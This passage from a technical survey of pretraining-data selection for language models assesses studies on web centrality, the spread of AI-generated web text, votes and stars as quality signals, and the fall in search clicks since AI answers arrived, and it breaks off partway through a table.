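Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, tested whether a model learns different things from central and peripheral sites, whereas the experiments above all tested whether more links are better. Their main measure was betweenness centrality, which counts how often a site lies on the shortest path between two others. In the web of four sites above, the club lies on four such paths, the encyclopedia and the newspaper on two each, and the beekeeper on none.

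They computed the measure for 13.9 million hosts, gave each page the score of its host, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each. The table shows average accuracy on 23 tasks. The averages are plain percentages, so they look higher than CORE scores.

| Pages selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8% |
| Most central, by a stand-in for PageRank | 39.6% |
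| Half most central, half least central, by betweenness | 41.4% |
| Highest scores from DCLM's classifier | 42.3% |
| Half central, half peripheral, combined with classifier scores | 43.8% |

PageRank failed again, but the even mixture beat the random sample by 1.6 points. Pages from the most and least central hosts seemed to help with different tasks. Those from the least central hosts raised the score on science and factual knowledge from 34.2% to 35.4%, while those from the most central hosts lowered it slightly. Both helped with symbolic reasoning. Facebook, Google and YouTube top the ranking, while the bottom includes a drama company and a blog of personal writing, so the periphery plausibly supplies facts that appear nowhere else.

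The size of the gain is less certain. Badoni and colleagues tried two centrality measures and several mixing ratios on the same 23 tasks, and the best score from several attempts usually overstates the real gain a bit. With models of 400 million parameters, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points. They take this as a sign that the benefit grows with model size, which is possible, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

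The last row of the table needs more caution. At first sight it is the strongest result, because all 18 ways of combining centrality with the classifier's score beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But before combining the two scores, Badoni and colleagues rescale each of them as

rescaled score = exp(score − highest score)

Facebook has the highest betweenness, at 0.198, and most hosts lie below 0.00001. After rescaling, Facebook scores 1 and nearly every other host scores about 0.82, so multiplying by this score hardly changes a ranking. If the formula was applied as printed, the classifier's scores determined almost all of the ranking, the "central" and "peripheral" halves contained much the same pages, and the 18 datasets overlapped so heavily that they amount to far fewer than 18 independent confirmations. Combining ranks instead of raw scores would resolve this with little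 compute, since the centrality scores take under nine hours of GPU time. The 41.4% result doesn't depend on this step.

Their text comes from the pool built for DCLM, which stops at the end of 2022, and ClueWeb22 is about as old. People had therefore written practically all of the peripheral pages that these experiments found to be as good as central ones or better.

### Where AI-generated text has spread

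That is no longer true. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, estimates how much of Common Crawl contains text that a language model wrote or revised, and breaks the figure down by how central the site is. The sample has 5.1 million pages from 505,974 domains, taken from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. In each crawl, the team sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank and sampled from every tier, because a simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the most central domains. Only pages with at least 500 characters of text counted.

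AI-text detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag isn't the share that contain AI text. If p is the true share, the flagged share f is

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the chance that the detector flags a page that does contain AI text. Solving for p gives

p = (f − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

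The main detector, an open model from the firm Pangram, detected about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written English pages. If it flagged 25% of some group of pages, the true share of AI-generated pages would be (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. The study uses a more complex Bayesian version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of pages.

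The team measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text and almost every flag had to be a mistake. The false positive rate varied widely. The open detector flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language, possibly because it was reacting to site templates. The team also ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two, while the open detector had flagged 1,593. Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written, so the team relied on benchmark texts, many of them from older models.

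By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated text, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. It varied a good deal by type of page:

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Second most central tier | 13.2% |
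| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The share rises at every step from the most central tier to the least central. The tiers also differ in language, page length and type of domain, but adjusting for these differences barely changes the gap. The adjusted share is 11.1% in the most central tier and 26.7% in the least central.

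The estimate of the overall level depends on assumptions about how the detectors' errors have changed since 2022. The team refitted the model in 16 other ways. The versions that allowed for both a change in errors and growth over time gave between 22.3% and 24.2%, while allowing no change in errors gave 27.7%. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift freely, the estimate for the final crawls fell to between 9% and 22%, because the rise in flagged pages could then be attributed to a rise in false positives. The second detector does little to resolve this uncertainty, since it did barely better than chance on real web pages. The true level could therefore lie well outside the published interval.

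The order of the tiers is better supported. It was the same in all 15 fits that allowed for both kinds of change, with estimates of AI text ranging from 10.4% to 12.0% in the most central tier and from 25.8% to 28.3% in the least central. The model could still exaggerate the gap because it allows false positive rates to vary by tier but assumes that detectors are equally sensitive in every tier. If organisations such as Harvard or the Financial Times edit their AI drafts more carefully than a roofing contractor does, detectors will miss more of the AI text on central sites.

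### What a cut-off by centrality would remove

A builder who wants less AI text might drop the two lowest tiers, which hold 99% of domains and 70.5% of pages. The four remaining tiers would be roughly 17 or 18% AI text, an estimate derived from the study's growth figures because it gives no combined share for them. Between December 2021 and August 2026, the overall AI share rose by 21.7 points, of which the two lowest tiers contributed 17.1 and the upper four 4.6. The upper four also had a little AI text, or apparent AI text, at the start, worth perhaps half a point of the total. Dividing the resulting 5.1 or 5.2 points by the upper tiers' 29.5% of pages gives the estimate. Without the starting half point, it would be 15.6%.

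For every 1,000 pages, the cut would work out roughly like this:

| | Pages | With AI text | Without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 236 | 764 |
| Removed | 705 | 184 | 521 |
| Kept | 295 | 52 | 243 |

The cut lowers the AI share from about 24% to 17 or 18%, but it also removes more than two thirds of the pages without AI text, nearly three for every AI page removed. The beekeeper's page would almost certainly be among them, since the lowest tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder's. If Badoni and colleagues are right about the periphery, the cut would also remove the pages that contribute most to factual knowledge. Keeping only the most central tier would lower the AI share to 11.6%, but that tier has only 2.7% of the pages.

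Centrality is therefore a poor filter against AI text, as it is for quality, because most of what it rejects is fine. It could still be useful as one input among several. A suspicious detector score is stronger evidence of AI text on a site that nobody links to than on a well-known one, because AI text was more common on unlinked sites. It is also sensible to divide a corpus into tiers for inspection, because an average of 24% can hide one part at 12% and another at 28%.

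The gap between the tiers may not last. New sites start with few incoming links, and much of the AI text is presumably on new sites, so part of the gap could reflect age. Some of these sites will move into more central tiers as they collect links. The share of AI text in the most central tier has also risen, from very little before 2022 to 11.6% now.

### Whether the links themselves are changing

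The tier figures describe the text on linked sites, and a site can keep its rank while the links to it change. The changes that would matter most to a corpus builder are people adding fewer links than before and AI-written sites linking to one another. Both may be happening, but neither *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* nor Ostendorff's study measures them directly.

Ostendorff provides indirect evidence that AI text did not overturn the order of established sites during a period when it was spreading quickly. The ranking of hosts by harmonic centrality in the graph from early 2024 had a correlation of about 0.85 or higher with the ranking some 15 months later. However, the comparison can cover only hosts that appear in both graphs, so it would miss a cluster of new AI-written sites that link to each other.

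Common Crawl publishes its web graphs, so others can measure both changes, but comparing the number of links in each release would be misleading. According to the study of AI text, Common Crawl changed its crawling policy during these years to fight link spam, which caused the number of domains in the graph to vary considerably. To see whether people link less, a researcher could take a fixed set of hosts that appear throughout, fetch the same number of pages from each at every date, and count links to other sites per page. Links on pages with and without AI text should be counted separately, because many AI pages full of links could hide a decline in the links that people add.

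For the second change, the researcher could label hosts on which most sampled pages contain AI text and see where their links go. Suppose 40% of the links from these hosts go to other hosts in the group, compared with 10% of the links from human-written sites in the same language, on the same topics and of similar centrality. That excess would suggest link farming or software that copies the same sources, and it would distort PageRank first, for the reason the 10,000 junk sites illustrate. For harmonic centrality, the researcher would track a smaller number, the count of AI-written sites that have obtained a link from a site near the centre.

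## Votes: Reddit karma, Stack Overflow scores and GitHub stars

There is surprisingly little experimental support for using votes to choose training text, although they should be a better guide than centrality because they apply to individual posts or answers rather than whole sites. On some sites, the number of votes has also fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared.

### Votes in the reference set

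Li and colleagues compared four reference sets for the DCLM classifier. For each set, they trained the classifier, kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pool, and trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from that tenth. In a separate experiment with the same training settings, they trained a model on the pool without classifier filtering, which provides a baseline.

| Positive examples for the classifier | Votes involved | CORE |
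|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | On answers, for half the examples | 41.0 |
| No classifier | None | 38.3 |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | On links, for part of the mix | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | None | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | On links, for all examples | 34.7 |

Only the combination of OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 beat the baseline. OpenWebText2, whose pages were all selected by Reddit karma, came last, 3.6 points below using no classifier. Li and colleagues lacked the compute to study how much scores vary between runs, but a gap this large is probably not due to chance.

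The linked pages could still be good training text, which this experiment didn't test. The classifier uses only words, and many of the words that set the linked pages apart may reflect topics that Reddit's users like to discuss rather than the quality of the pages.

It is also unclear how much votes contributed to the winning score. The 2.7-point gain over the baseline could come from GPT-4's prose in OpenHermes, the question-and-answer format, the way people explain things on ELI5, or the votes that picked one answer out of several. Li and colleagues always used OpenHermes and ELI5 together. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* did too, and its alternative, a classifier trained on the top-scoring part of its own corpus, replaced both sources at once. No published ablation appears to separate the two sources.

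Such an ablation would be practical. A builder could train models on the pages selected with each of three reference sets: OpenHermes alone, ELI5's top answers, and random answers from the same threads. The difference between top and random answers would show what the votes on answers add. Comparing OpenHermes with the random answers would show whether the forum beats GPT-4's prose regardless of votes. DCLM's rule also uses votes to choose the threads, so a careful builder would add a fourth set that ignores scores entirely. Li and colleagues put the training time for a 1.4-billion-parameter model at 240 hours on one H100 GPU, so three runs for each of the four sets would take 2,880 GPU hours. For ten datasets, scores at that size had a correlation of 0.956 with those at 7 billion parameters.

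### GitHub stars and code

Researchers have tested votes more directly for code. On GitHub, where programmers share their projects, users can star a repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. Some do this because they admire the project, and others to find it again. *The Pile* and other datasets used stars as a proxy for quality.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with models of 1.1 billion parameters trained on Java, JavaScript and Python. One model learned from all files that passed the usual cleaning steps, and another only from files in repositories with at least 5 stars. One test required the models to reproduce a single missing line of code exactly.

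| Language | All files | Files with 5+ stars | Correct lines, all files | Correct lines, 5+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |

The star filter also hurt performance when the models had to write whole functions from a description. With 100 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three languages.

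The filter removed 69% of the data, but each model still processed 118 billion tokens, so the model trained on starred code saw the same files more often. This repetition could explain some of its worse performance. But Ben Allal and colleagues say the gap opened early in training, which suggests that the starred code was also worse training data.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *OpenCoder*, using models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same threshold. The star filter again led to a worse model, even though the model predicted its own training text better (it had a lower training loss). They suggest that starred code is better on average but less diverse. Less diverse code is easier to predict but teaches a model less, which would explain both results. Their evidence is a plot in which the filtered files cover a different and narrower range than the originals.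 A stronger test would compare starred and unstarred code with the same mix of topics, project sizes and file types, because if the starred code still did worse, diversity couldn't be the reason.

The benchmarks may also be part of the reason. They mostly test short, self-contained functions, which are common in students' collections of solved exercises, but those collections rarely get 5 stars. Popular repositories consist of larger programs, whose files make less sense on their own. Training on starred code might therefore help a model work within a large project, but neither experiment measured this.

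*Dolma* nevertheless drops code from repositories with few or no stars. Its builders adopted that rule along with others, such as limits on the share of comments, so their choice is not evidence that filtering by stars helped. Two experiments gave evidence against a cut-off at 5 stars, and none isolated a benefit, so builders have little reason to use such a cut-off.

Dataset builders can still safely use stars to choose which copy of a duplicated file to keep. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the code files they collected were exact copies of others. From each group of identical files, they kept the one with the most stars and the latest change. Because the files are identical, discarding the rest loses no code, and a mistaken or fake star does almost no harm.

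### Fewer questions and fewer votes

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers and the largest site in the Stack Exchange network. Users vote on questions and answers, and whoever asked can mark one answer as accepted. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gives many of the same answers within seconds. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to other websites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

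Question volume has fallen much further since. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, counted questions about 30 programming languages up to November 2025. By then, volume was about 80% below the level projected from the pre-ChatGPT trend. The exact figure depends on extending a two-year trend by three years, but the decline would be large under any plausible trend.

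The best evidence on votes comes from a smaller site in the same network as Stack Overflow, where developers ask about the Ethereum blockchain. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) analysed all 54,637 questions from ten years.

| Year | Questions | Share answered | Answered questions with an accepted answer | Median wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
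| 2016 | 4,014 | 88% | 60% | 2.3 hours |
| 2018 | 10,392 | 86% | 48% | 1.4 hours |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 79% | 50% | 2.6 hours |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 82% | 40% | 3.4 hours |
| 2025 | 873 | 69% | 35% | 12.8 hours |

Questions fell by 90% between 2022 and 2025, and accepted answers fell slightly more, from about 2,740 to 212. Anyone collecting accepted answers as positive examples would get fewer from all of 2025 than the site used to produce in a month.

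AI may not be the main cause of the drop in questions. Questions had already fallen by 64% between 2018 and 2020, when cryptocurrency prices slumped, and another slump began in 2022. Abdelaziz concludes that the records can't be used to separate the effect of AI from that of the slump. The decline in acceptance is even harder to blame on chatbots, because 19 points of it came between 2016 and 2022, before they were available, and 5 points came after that.

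Fewer votes also make each score less reliable. Suppose upvotes arrive independently, nobody votes down, and an answer can expect 8 upvotes while a rival answer, half as popular, can expect 4. If voting declines, both expectations shrink in proportion. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, then gives these chances:

| Voting level | Better answer expects | It gets at least 5 votes | It outscores its rival |
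|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 votes | 90% | 85% |
| Half | 4 votes | 37% | 73% |
| A quarter | 2 votes | 5% | 61% |

A filter with a fixed threshold of 5 would discard nearly all such answers once voting fell to a quarter of its earlier level, even though readers liked them just as much. Lowering the threshold to 1 or 2 would keep them, but wouldn't restore the lost information about which answers are better. In the last row, the better answer gets the higher score only 61% of the time, ties 21% of the time and gets the lower score 18% of the time.

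### Reddit's different course

The decline on Stack Exchange doesn't seem to extend to Reddit as a whole. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give factual advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities whose members mostly share projects and photos. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones between the six months from December 2021 and the same months a year later, whereas they should have fallen if people were taking their questions to ChatGPT. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of 14%.

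Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison for 66 earlier dates on which nothing relevant happened. They found that some types of community were already drifting apart by 10 to 20% a year, about as much as several studies had attributed to ChatGPT. This is a good reason to distrust modest estimates that lack a comparison group from the same months. Drift of that size could hardly explain Stack Overflow's 80% shortfall, though.

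Half a year is a short time, and most people had not yet tried a chatbot. Over a longer period ending in November 2025, posts in the advice communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby ones. But during that period Google began to license Reddit's content and changed how its search pages present answers, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Ibrahim and Zaki's study also counts posts, not votes, so it can't show whether fewer readers are voting in communities that keep posting.

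ELI5, the forum that matters most to corpus builders, is an exception. It belongs to a group of six "curiosity" communities in which posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the group had already been falling at about that rate for at least five years, a cumulative relative loss of roughly 63%. If ELI5 followed its group, builders who want fresh votes from it have a supply problem that long predates ChatGPT and probably won't end even if people tire of chatbots.

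### Harder questions and newer users

When people take only some of their questions elsewhere, the remaining votes are cast on a different mix of questions. Han and colleagues sampled 30 Python questions from Stack Overflow for every day of the five years and had a language model sort them by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

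The model that did the sorting is a weak point. Han and colleagues checked it against the 124 questions on which four human annotators agreed, out of 324 they had looked at, so the check covers only the clear cases. A second measure, which counts branches and loops in the code that people post, also rose after ChatGPT's release, but by only 4.9% above its earlier trend across 13 languages. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is less certain.

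The number of advanced questions has probably fallen too. If Python questions fell by the same 80% as questions overall, about 4 basic questions arrived for every 100 that the old trend would have brought, compared with around 70 or 80 for every 100 advanced ones. Recent high-scoring answers would include many solutions to obscure problems and few explanations of basics such as loops. A classifier trained on them might give low scores to pages for beginners, including many that people still find useful.

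Han and colleagues also grouped the Python questions into 50 topics. The ten that were most common before ChatGPT shrank as a share of the total, while the ten rarest grew. This can help a builder who already has years of answers on common topics, because the new questions cover what the old ones missed. But it also means that the average score may change from one year to the next even if the quality of the answers doesn't.

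The askers also changed. On the Ethereum site, users with a reputation below 100 asked 41% of questions before 2023 and 66% afterwards. Reputation is a total built up from votes on a user's past posts. Acceptance depends heavily on who asks. Askers with a reputation below 10 accepted an answer to 20% of their questions, compared with 67% for those at 10,000 or above. Acceptance rates differed by at most 17 percentage points across the 22 topics that Abdelaziz identified. Newcomers get fewer answers, and perhaps many never return to mark the one that helped, so an answer without an acceptance mark may be just as good as one that has it.

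A simple calculation shows how much of a decline comes from a changed mix. If w is the share of questions from group k in the old period, and a is the acceptance rate for that group in the new period, then

rate at the old mix = sum of w(k, old) × a(k, new), over all groups k

The acceptance rate across all questions fell by 9.5 points between 2016–2022 and 2023–2025, to 29.7%. With the old mix of askers, it would have fallen only to 35.3%, so the change in mix accounts for 5.6 points, or 59% of the fall. That is an upper limit, because Abdelaziz had only each user's final reputation, and recent users have had less time to build one. By the same calculation, changes in the mix of topics account for less than 1% of the fall.

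An accepted answer can also be wrong. The asker marks what seemed to work, and Abdelaziz warns that accepted code can contain security holes. The site has always had this problem, but it means that losing the signal matters somewhat less.

### AI-written comments and what they earn

Votes could still protect a corpus against AI-generated text if readers recognised it and voted it down. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied this in *Machines in the Crowd?*, which covers 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They ran an AI-text detector on 9 million comments, leaving out any under 250 tokens because detectors are unreliable on short text. They flagged a comment only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was AI-generated.

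The table shows the highest monthly share in each of five types of community.

| Type of community | Highest share flagged | Community | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers | February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.3% | r/askscience | July 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 3.1% | r/funny | May 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.3% | r/politics | September 2023 |

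Most months were well below these peaks. The strict threshold keeps the estimates low, and reducing it to 95% would double the overall estimate. The detector also flagged comments in r/teenagers from before ChatGPT existed. Many of these were repetitive and had no punctuation, and they may have been written by older software or by human teenagers. The data end in December 2024, so the shares could be quite different now.

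La Cava and colleagues compared votes on flagged and unflagged comments in each community and month with at least 50 of each, which gave 102 comparisons. They report no reliable difference in 76 and a clear difference in 26, though their breakdown by community lists only 24 of these. Where the difference was clear, flagged comments scored higher in every case except r/worldnews in June 2023.

They measure the size of the difference with Cliff's delta, which for comments drawn at random from each group is

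δ = P(flagged comment scores higher) − P(unflagged comment scores higher)

In the relationship advice community, which accounts for ten of the cases, δ averaged 0.28. Ignoring ties, the flagged comment would score higher in 64% of such pairings. This probably overstates the advantage, because La Cava and colleagues calculated δ only from the random resamples where the difference was statistically significant.

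This comparison doesn't establish that Reddit's users prefer AI text. The flagged comments were longer in every type of community (in the support communities, for example, the averages were 339 and 265 words), and a long answer to a plea for advice may well earn more votes whoever wrote it. The comparison also doesn't control for the topic, the author's following or how soon after the post a comment appeared. Seven of the cases come from r/teenagers, where the flags are doubtful.

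For a corpus builder, the cause matters less than the fact that karma didn't keep AI text out. In one month on ELI5, comments flagged as AI-generated scored higher than the others, so a pipeline that takes the top answer from each thread would have tended to pick them. Corpus builders can no longer assume that a high score means a human wrote the text.

Ibrahim and Zaki found that between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, and comments showed no such extra rise. This comparison misses any increase that affected both groups equally. It also depends on how well the detectors work. On comments, the main detector could identify text from GPT-4o but did little better than chance on DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. A second detector did better but still missed many comments from those two models.

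AI-written text appears to have increased more in the six curiosity communities than in the advice communities. The share of AI-written posts rose by an estimated 5 to 8 points more in the curiosity communities than in the hobby communities, depending on which model's text was used to calibrate the detector. For comments, the estimated difference is about 6 points with one detector and about 2 with the other. Six communities are too few for a firm conclusion, but ELI5 is one of them, so a builder should check its recent threads before using them as positive examples.

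### Fake votes

Even when people write the posts, votes are of little use as a quality signal if the voters are fake. Digg, a site where users vote on links, closed its 2026 beta because it could not trust its votes. The company based that judgement on information that outsiders don't have, and its case doesn't show how common fake votes are on other sites.

GitHub is easier to study because it publicly shows which accounts starred a repository. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identifies 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts suspected of involvement in fake-star campaigns. The involvement is only suspected because such studies have to infer fraud from patterns of activity. The totals also don't measure what share of the code in a training corpus comes from these repositories, which a builder would need to know.

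Low thresholds are the easiest to cheat. Five accounts can lift any repository over the star threshold that Ben Allal and colleagues tested, and three can reach OpenWebText2's threshold of 3 karma. A higher threshold requires more fake votes, but it also removes more honest work, and the star experiments suggest that even a threshold of 5 removes too much. Selecting the top answer within a thread becomes easier to manipulate as voting declines, because if the honest answers have only 2 and 3 votes, a cheat needs only 4.

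Outsiders can't look for fake votes on Reddit in the same way, because the site publishes a post's net score but not who voted on it, which only Reddit can see. A builder who gets data from a platform under a contract could ask for scores that exclude votes from suspicious accounts, or at least for the number of votes that the platform later removed.

### Access to the data

Votes can also become harder for AI builders to get, even while people keep casting them. In 2023, Reddit changed what it charges for API access, and many communities restricted posting in protest. Ibrahim and Zaki took their data from Arctic Shift, an independent archive that continues Pushshift, the archive La Cava and colleagues used. These archives are enough for research on trends, but a company that wants to train a commercial model on the text also needs permission. Reddit and Stack Overflow have both signed agreements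 with AI companies.

Stack Exchange's records are easier to obtain. Han and colleagues used a public snapshot from January 2026 that contains over 60 million Stack Overflow questions and answers. The network also has an online query tool, but according to Abdelaziz, its exports truncate texts longer than 15,000 characters. This affects only 0.4% of questions on the Ethereum site, but those are the longest and possibly among the most thorough.

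A post's recorded score also depends on when the archive fetched it, which might be an hour or several years after the post appeared. The same threshold of 5 can therefore select different posts in different archives. Reusing an old public dataset, as *Olmo 3* did for ELI5, avoids this inconsistency but means accepting an older standard.

### Checks on vote data

Most of these problems are visible in the data before anyone trains a model. A curator who has votes from a platform can check the following:

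- For each community and month, count the posts, the votes per post and the share of posts that reach the threshold. If posts hold steady while votes per post fall, readers have stopped voting and a fixed threshold will discard good text.
- Give every post the same time to collect votes. On the Ethereum site, 97.2% of acceptances came within 104 days, so scores for the last three or four months would be misleadingly low there. Other sites need their own figure.
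- Where the platform publishes individual votes, split them at random into two halves, rank the posts by each half and compare the rankings. If the two barely agree, the scores are mostly chance, and no choice of threshold will fix that.
- Sort a sample from an old period and a recent one by difficulty, topic and the author's experience, then recalculate the recent average with the old mix. What remains of the change is more likely to reflect how people vote.
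- Run an AI-text detector on high-scoring and low-scoring posts of similar length, and on posts from before 2022 to find its false-positive rate in that community. If the corrected share of AI text is no lower among the high scorers, votes aren't screening it out.
- Where voters are visible, look for accounts that voted for only one project, accounts that all voted within the same few hours, and groups that keep voting for the same things. Remove them, apply the threshold again and count how many documents drop out.
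- Build four reference sets, using top answers and random answers from before 2022 and from the past year, and score the same pool of pages with a classifier trained on each. If the old and new sets choose different pages even with random answers, the writing on the forum has changed. If they differ only with top answers, the voting has.

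## Clicks: what is lost when AI answers the question

Anyone can look up a Reddit post's score, but search companies keep most records of what people click on. Open pipelines therefore hardly use clicks, and none of the eight recipes compared earlier relies on them directly. Clicks can still affect a corpus if its builders used a search engine to help choose pages. When people read an AI answer instead of opening a page, the search engine records fewer clicks, and the remaining clicks can be misleading.

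### How clicks reach a corpus

The clearest case is ClueWeb22, the collection that Yu, Liu and Xiong used for their crawling experiments. Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (2022) sampled its 10 billion pages from the index of a commercial search engine, partly with pretraining in mind. The search engine already had a model that predicted how likely a page was to get a satisfied click, from any user and for any query. The model learned from real clicks, but its inputs included a page's links, domain, text and structure, so it could also score pages that nobody had clicked on.

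Overwijk and colleagues took 200 million pages from the group with the highest scores, 1.8 billion from the next group and 8 billion from the tail. They left out the lowest group, which held most of the pages the crawler had discovered, because its quality looked poor on inspection. On Wikipedia, articles tended to score highest, followed by lists and category pages, then templates and discussion pages. This order is sensible, but it is much easier to tell an article from a template than a good article from a poor one.

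This selection may also have made counting links less useful in the crawling experiments than it would be on the raw web, because a click model that used links as an input had already removed the worst pages.

Recorded clicks alone would cover too little of the web. *MS MARCO Web Search* (Chen, Buractaon and colleagues, 2024) matched ClueWeb22's pages with a year of click logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing to provide training data for search systems. Its larger dataset has 62.3 million pairs of a query and a clicked page. Even if every pair had a different page, they would cover only 0.6% of ClueWeb22's 10 billion pages. The true share of pages with clicks must be higher, since the pairs are a sample and leave out rare queries, but a filter that required recorded clicks would probably still discard most of the web.

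For other corpora, the dependence on clicks is mostly an inference. Overwijk and colleagues write that Google and DeepMind used proprietary resources to build better web corpora for models such as PaLM, and that perhaps only companies with a search business could do this, but they don't say that those resources included clicks. A corpus built from search results also depends on whatever shaped their ranking, which plausibly includes clicks. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, AI Overviews work together with Google's ordinary ranking systems, so rankings matter for AI answers too.

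### How far clicks have fallen

Chartbeat, a firm that measures traffic for publishers, has some of the most direct figures. *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (Chartbeat, 2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34% across the firm's network between December 2024 and December 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites a later Chartbeat report in which Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, twice as steeply as in the year before. If the earlier fall was 20%, these publishers had about 48% of their referrals left after two years (0.80 × 0.60). The 34% figure is safer to rely on, because the 40% comes from a second-hand article drafted by an AI system.

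Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Chatbots haven't made up for the lost traffic, since they supply less than 1% of page views in Chartbeat's network.

The share of US Google searches that end in a click fell from about 40% in 2024 to 32% in the first four months of 2026, according to SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026). SparkToro warns that the two figures come from different panels of users, so the change of panel may account for part of the drop. Both figures include clicks on adverts and on Google's own sites.

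*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows US visits to top news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The drop probably exaggerates the trend, because the series starts at its peak, in the month of a presidential election. The series also includes visits that didn't begin with a search.

Total traffic has fallen less than search traffic. Press Gazette reports that page views across Chartbeat's network fell by only 6% in 2025, which Chartbeat's chief executive called "well within normal fluctuation". More readers arrived through private messages or from other pages on the same site. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search* found that search still supplied 19% of traffic to 565 US and UK publishers in July 2025, about the same as in 2019. But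 that figure includes Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, which now sends publishers more readers than ordinary search does. For a corpus builder, a click in Discover is weaker evidence of a page's quality. The reader hasn't asked a question, so the click shows that the headline was attractive but is little evidence that the page answers anything.

### How much of the fall AI answers caused

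Publishers were losing readers before Google's AI answers arrived. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 newspaper sites. Until Google introduced AI Overviews in the US in May 2024, visits from search held steady while direct visits, where people go straight to a site, declined. Afterward, both fell. AI Overviews can't explain the earlier loss, although chatbots might explain part of it. Google also changed its ranking algorithm in August 2024, so timing alone doesn't show why search visits fell.

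Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia to separate AI Overviews from such general trends. They compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, because Google had not yet made AI Overviews a default feature in Germany. After May 2024, average monthly visits per article fell from 4,222 to 3,559 in English and from 624 to 557 in German. The ratio of the two changes gives the effect:

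(3,559 / 4,222) / (557 / 624) − 1 = 0.843 / 0.892 − 1 = −5.5%

English visits fell by 16%, but German visits fell by 11% without AI Overviews, so about two thirds of the English decline had other causes. A comparison with French articles puts the effect at −4.8%. These figures understate the effect of an overview appearing, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US and Google showed overviews for only some searches. The result is also somewhat fragile, because it would no longer be statistically significant if visits in the two languages had diverged for unrelated reasons by a little over 40% of the largest such divergence before May 2024.

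Studies of individual searches find much larger effects. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the form of the query and each person's habits. But the questions that bring up an overview might have drawn fewer clicks even without one. The researchers also collected the result pages in April, so they may have misjudged which March searches had shown an overview.

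A randomised experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), avoids both problems. It recruited 1,065 US desktop Chrome users, who installed a browser extension. For a random group of them, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of that group noticed no change or weren't sure.

| Type of search | Clicks per search, overviews visible | Clicks per search, overviews hidden | Effect of overviews |
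|---|---|---|---|
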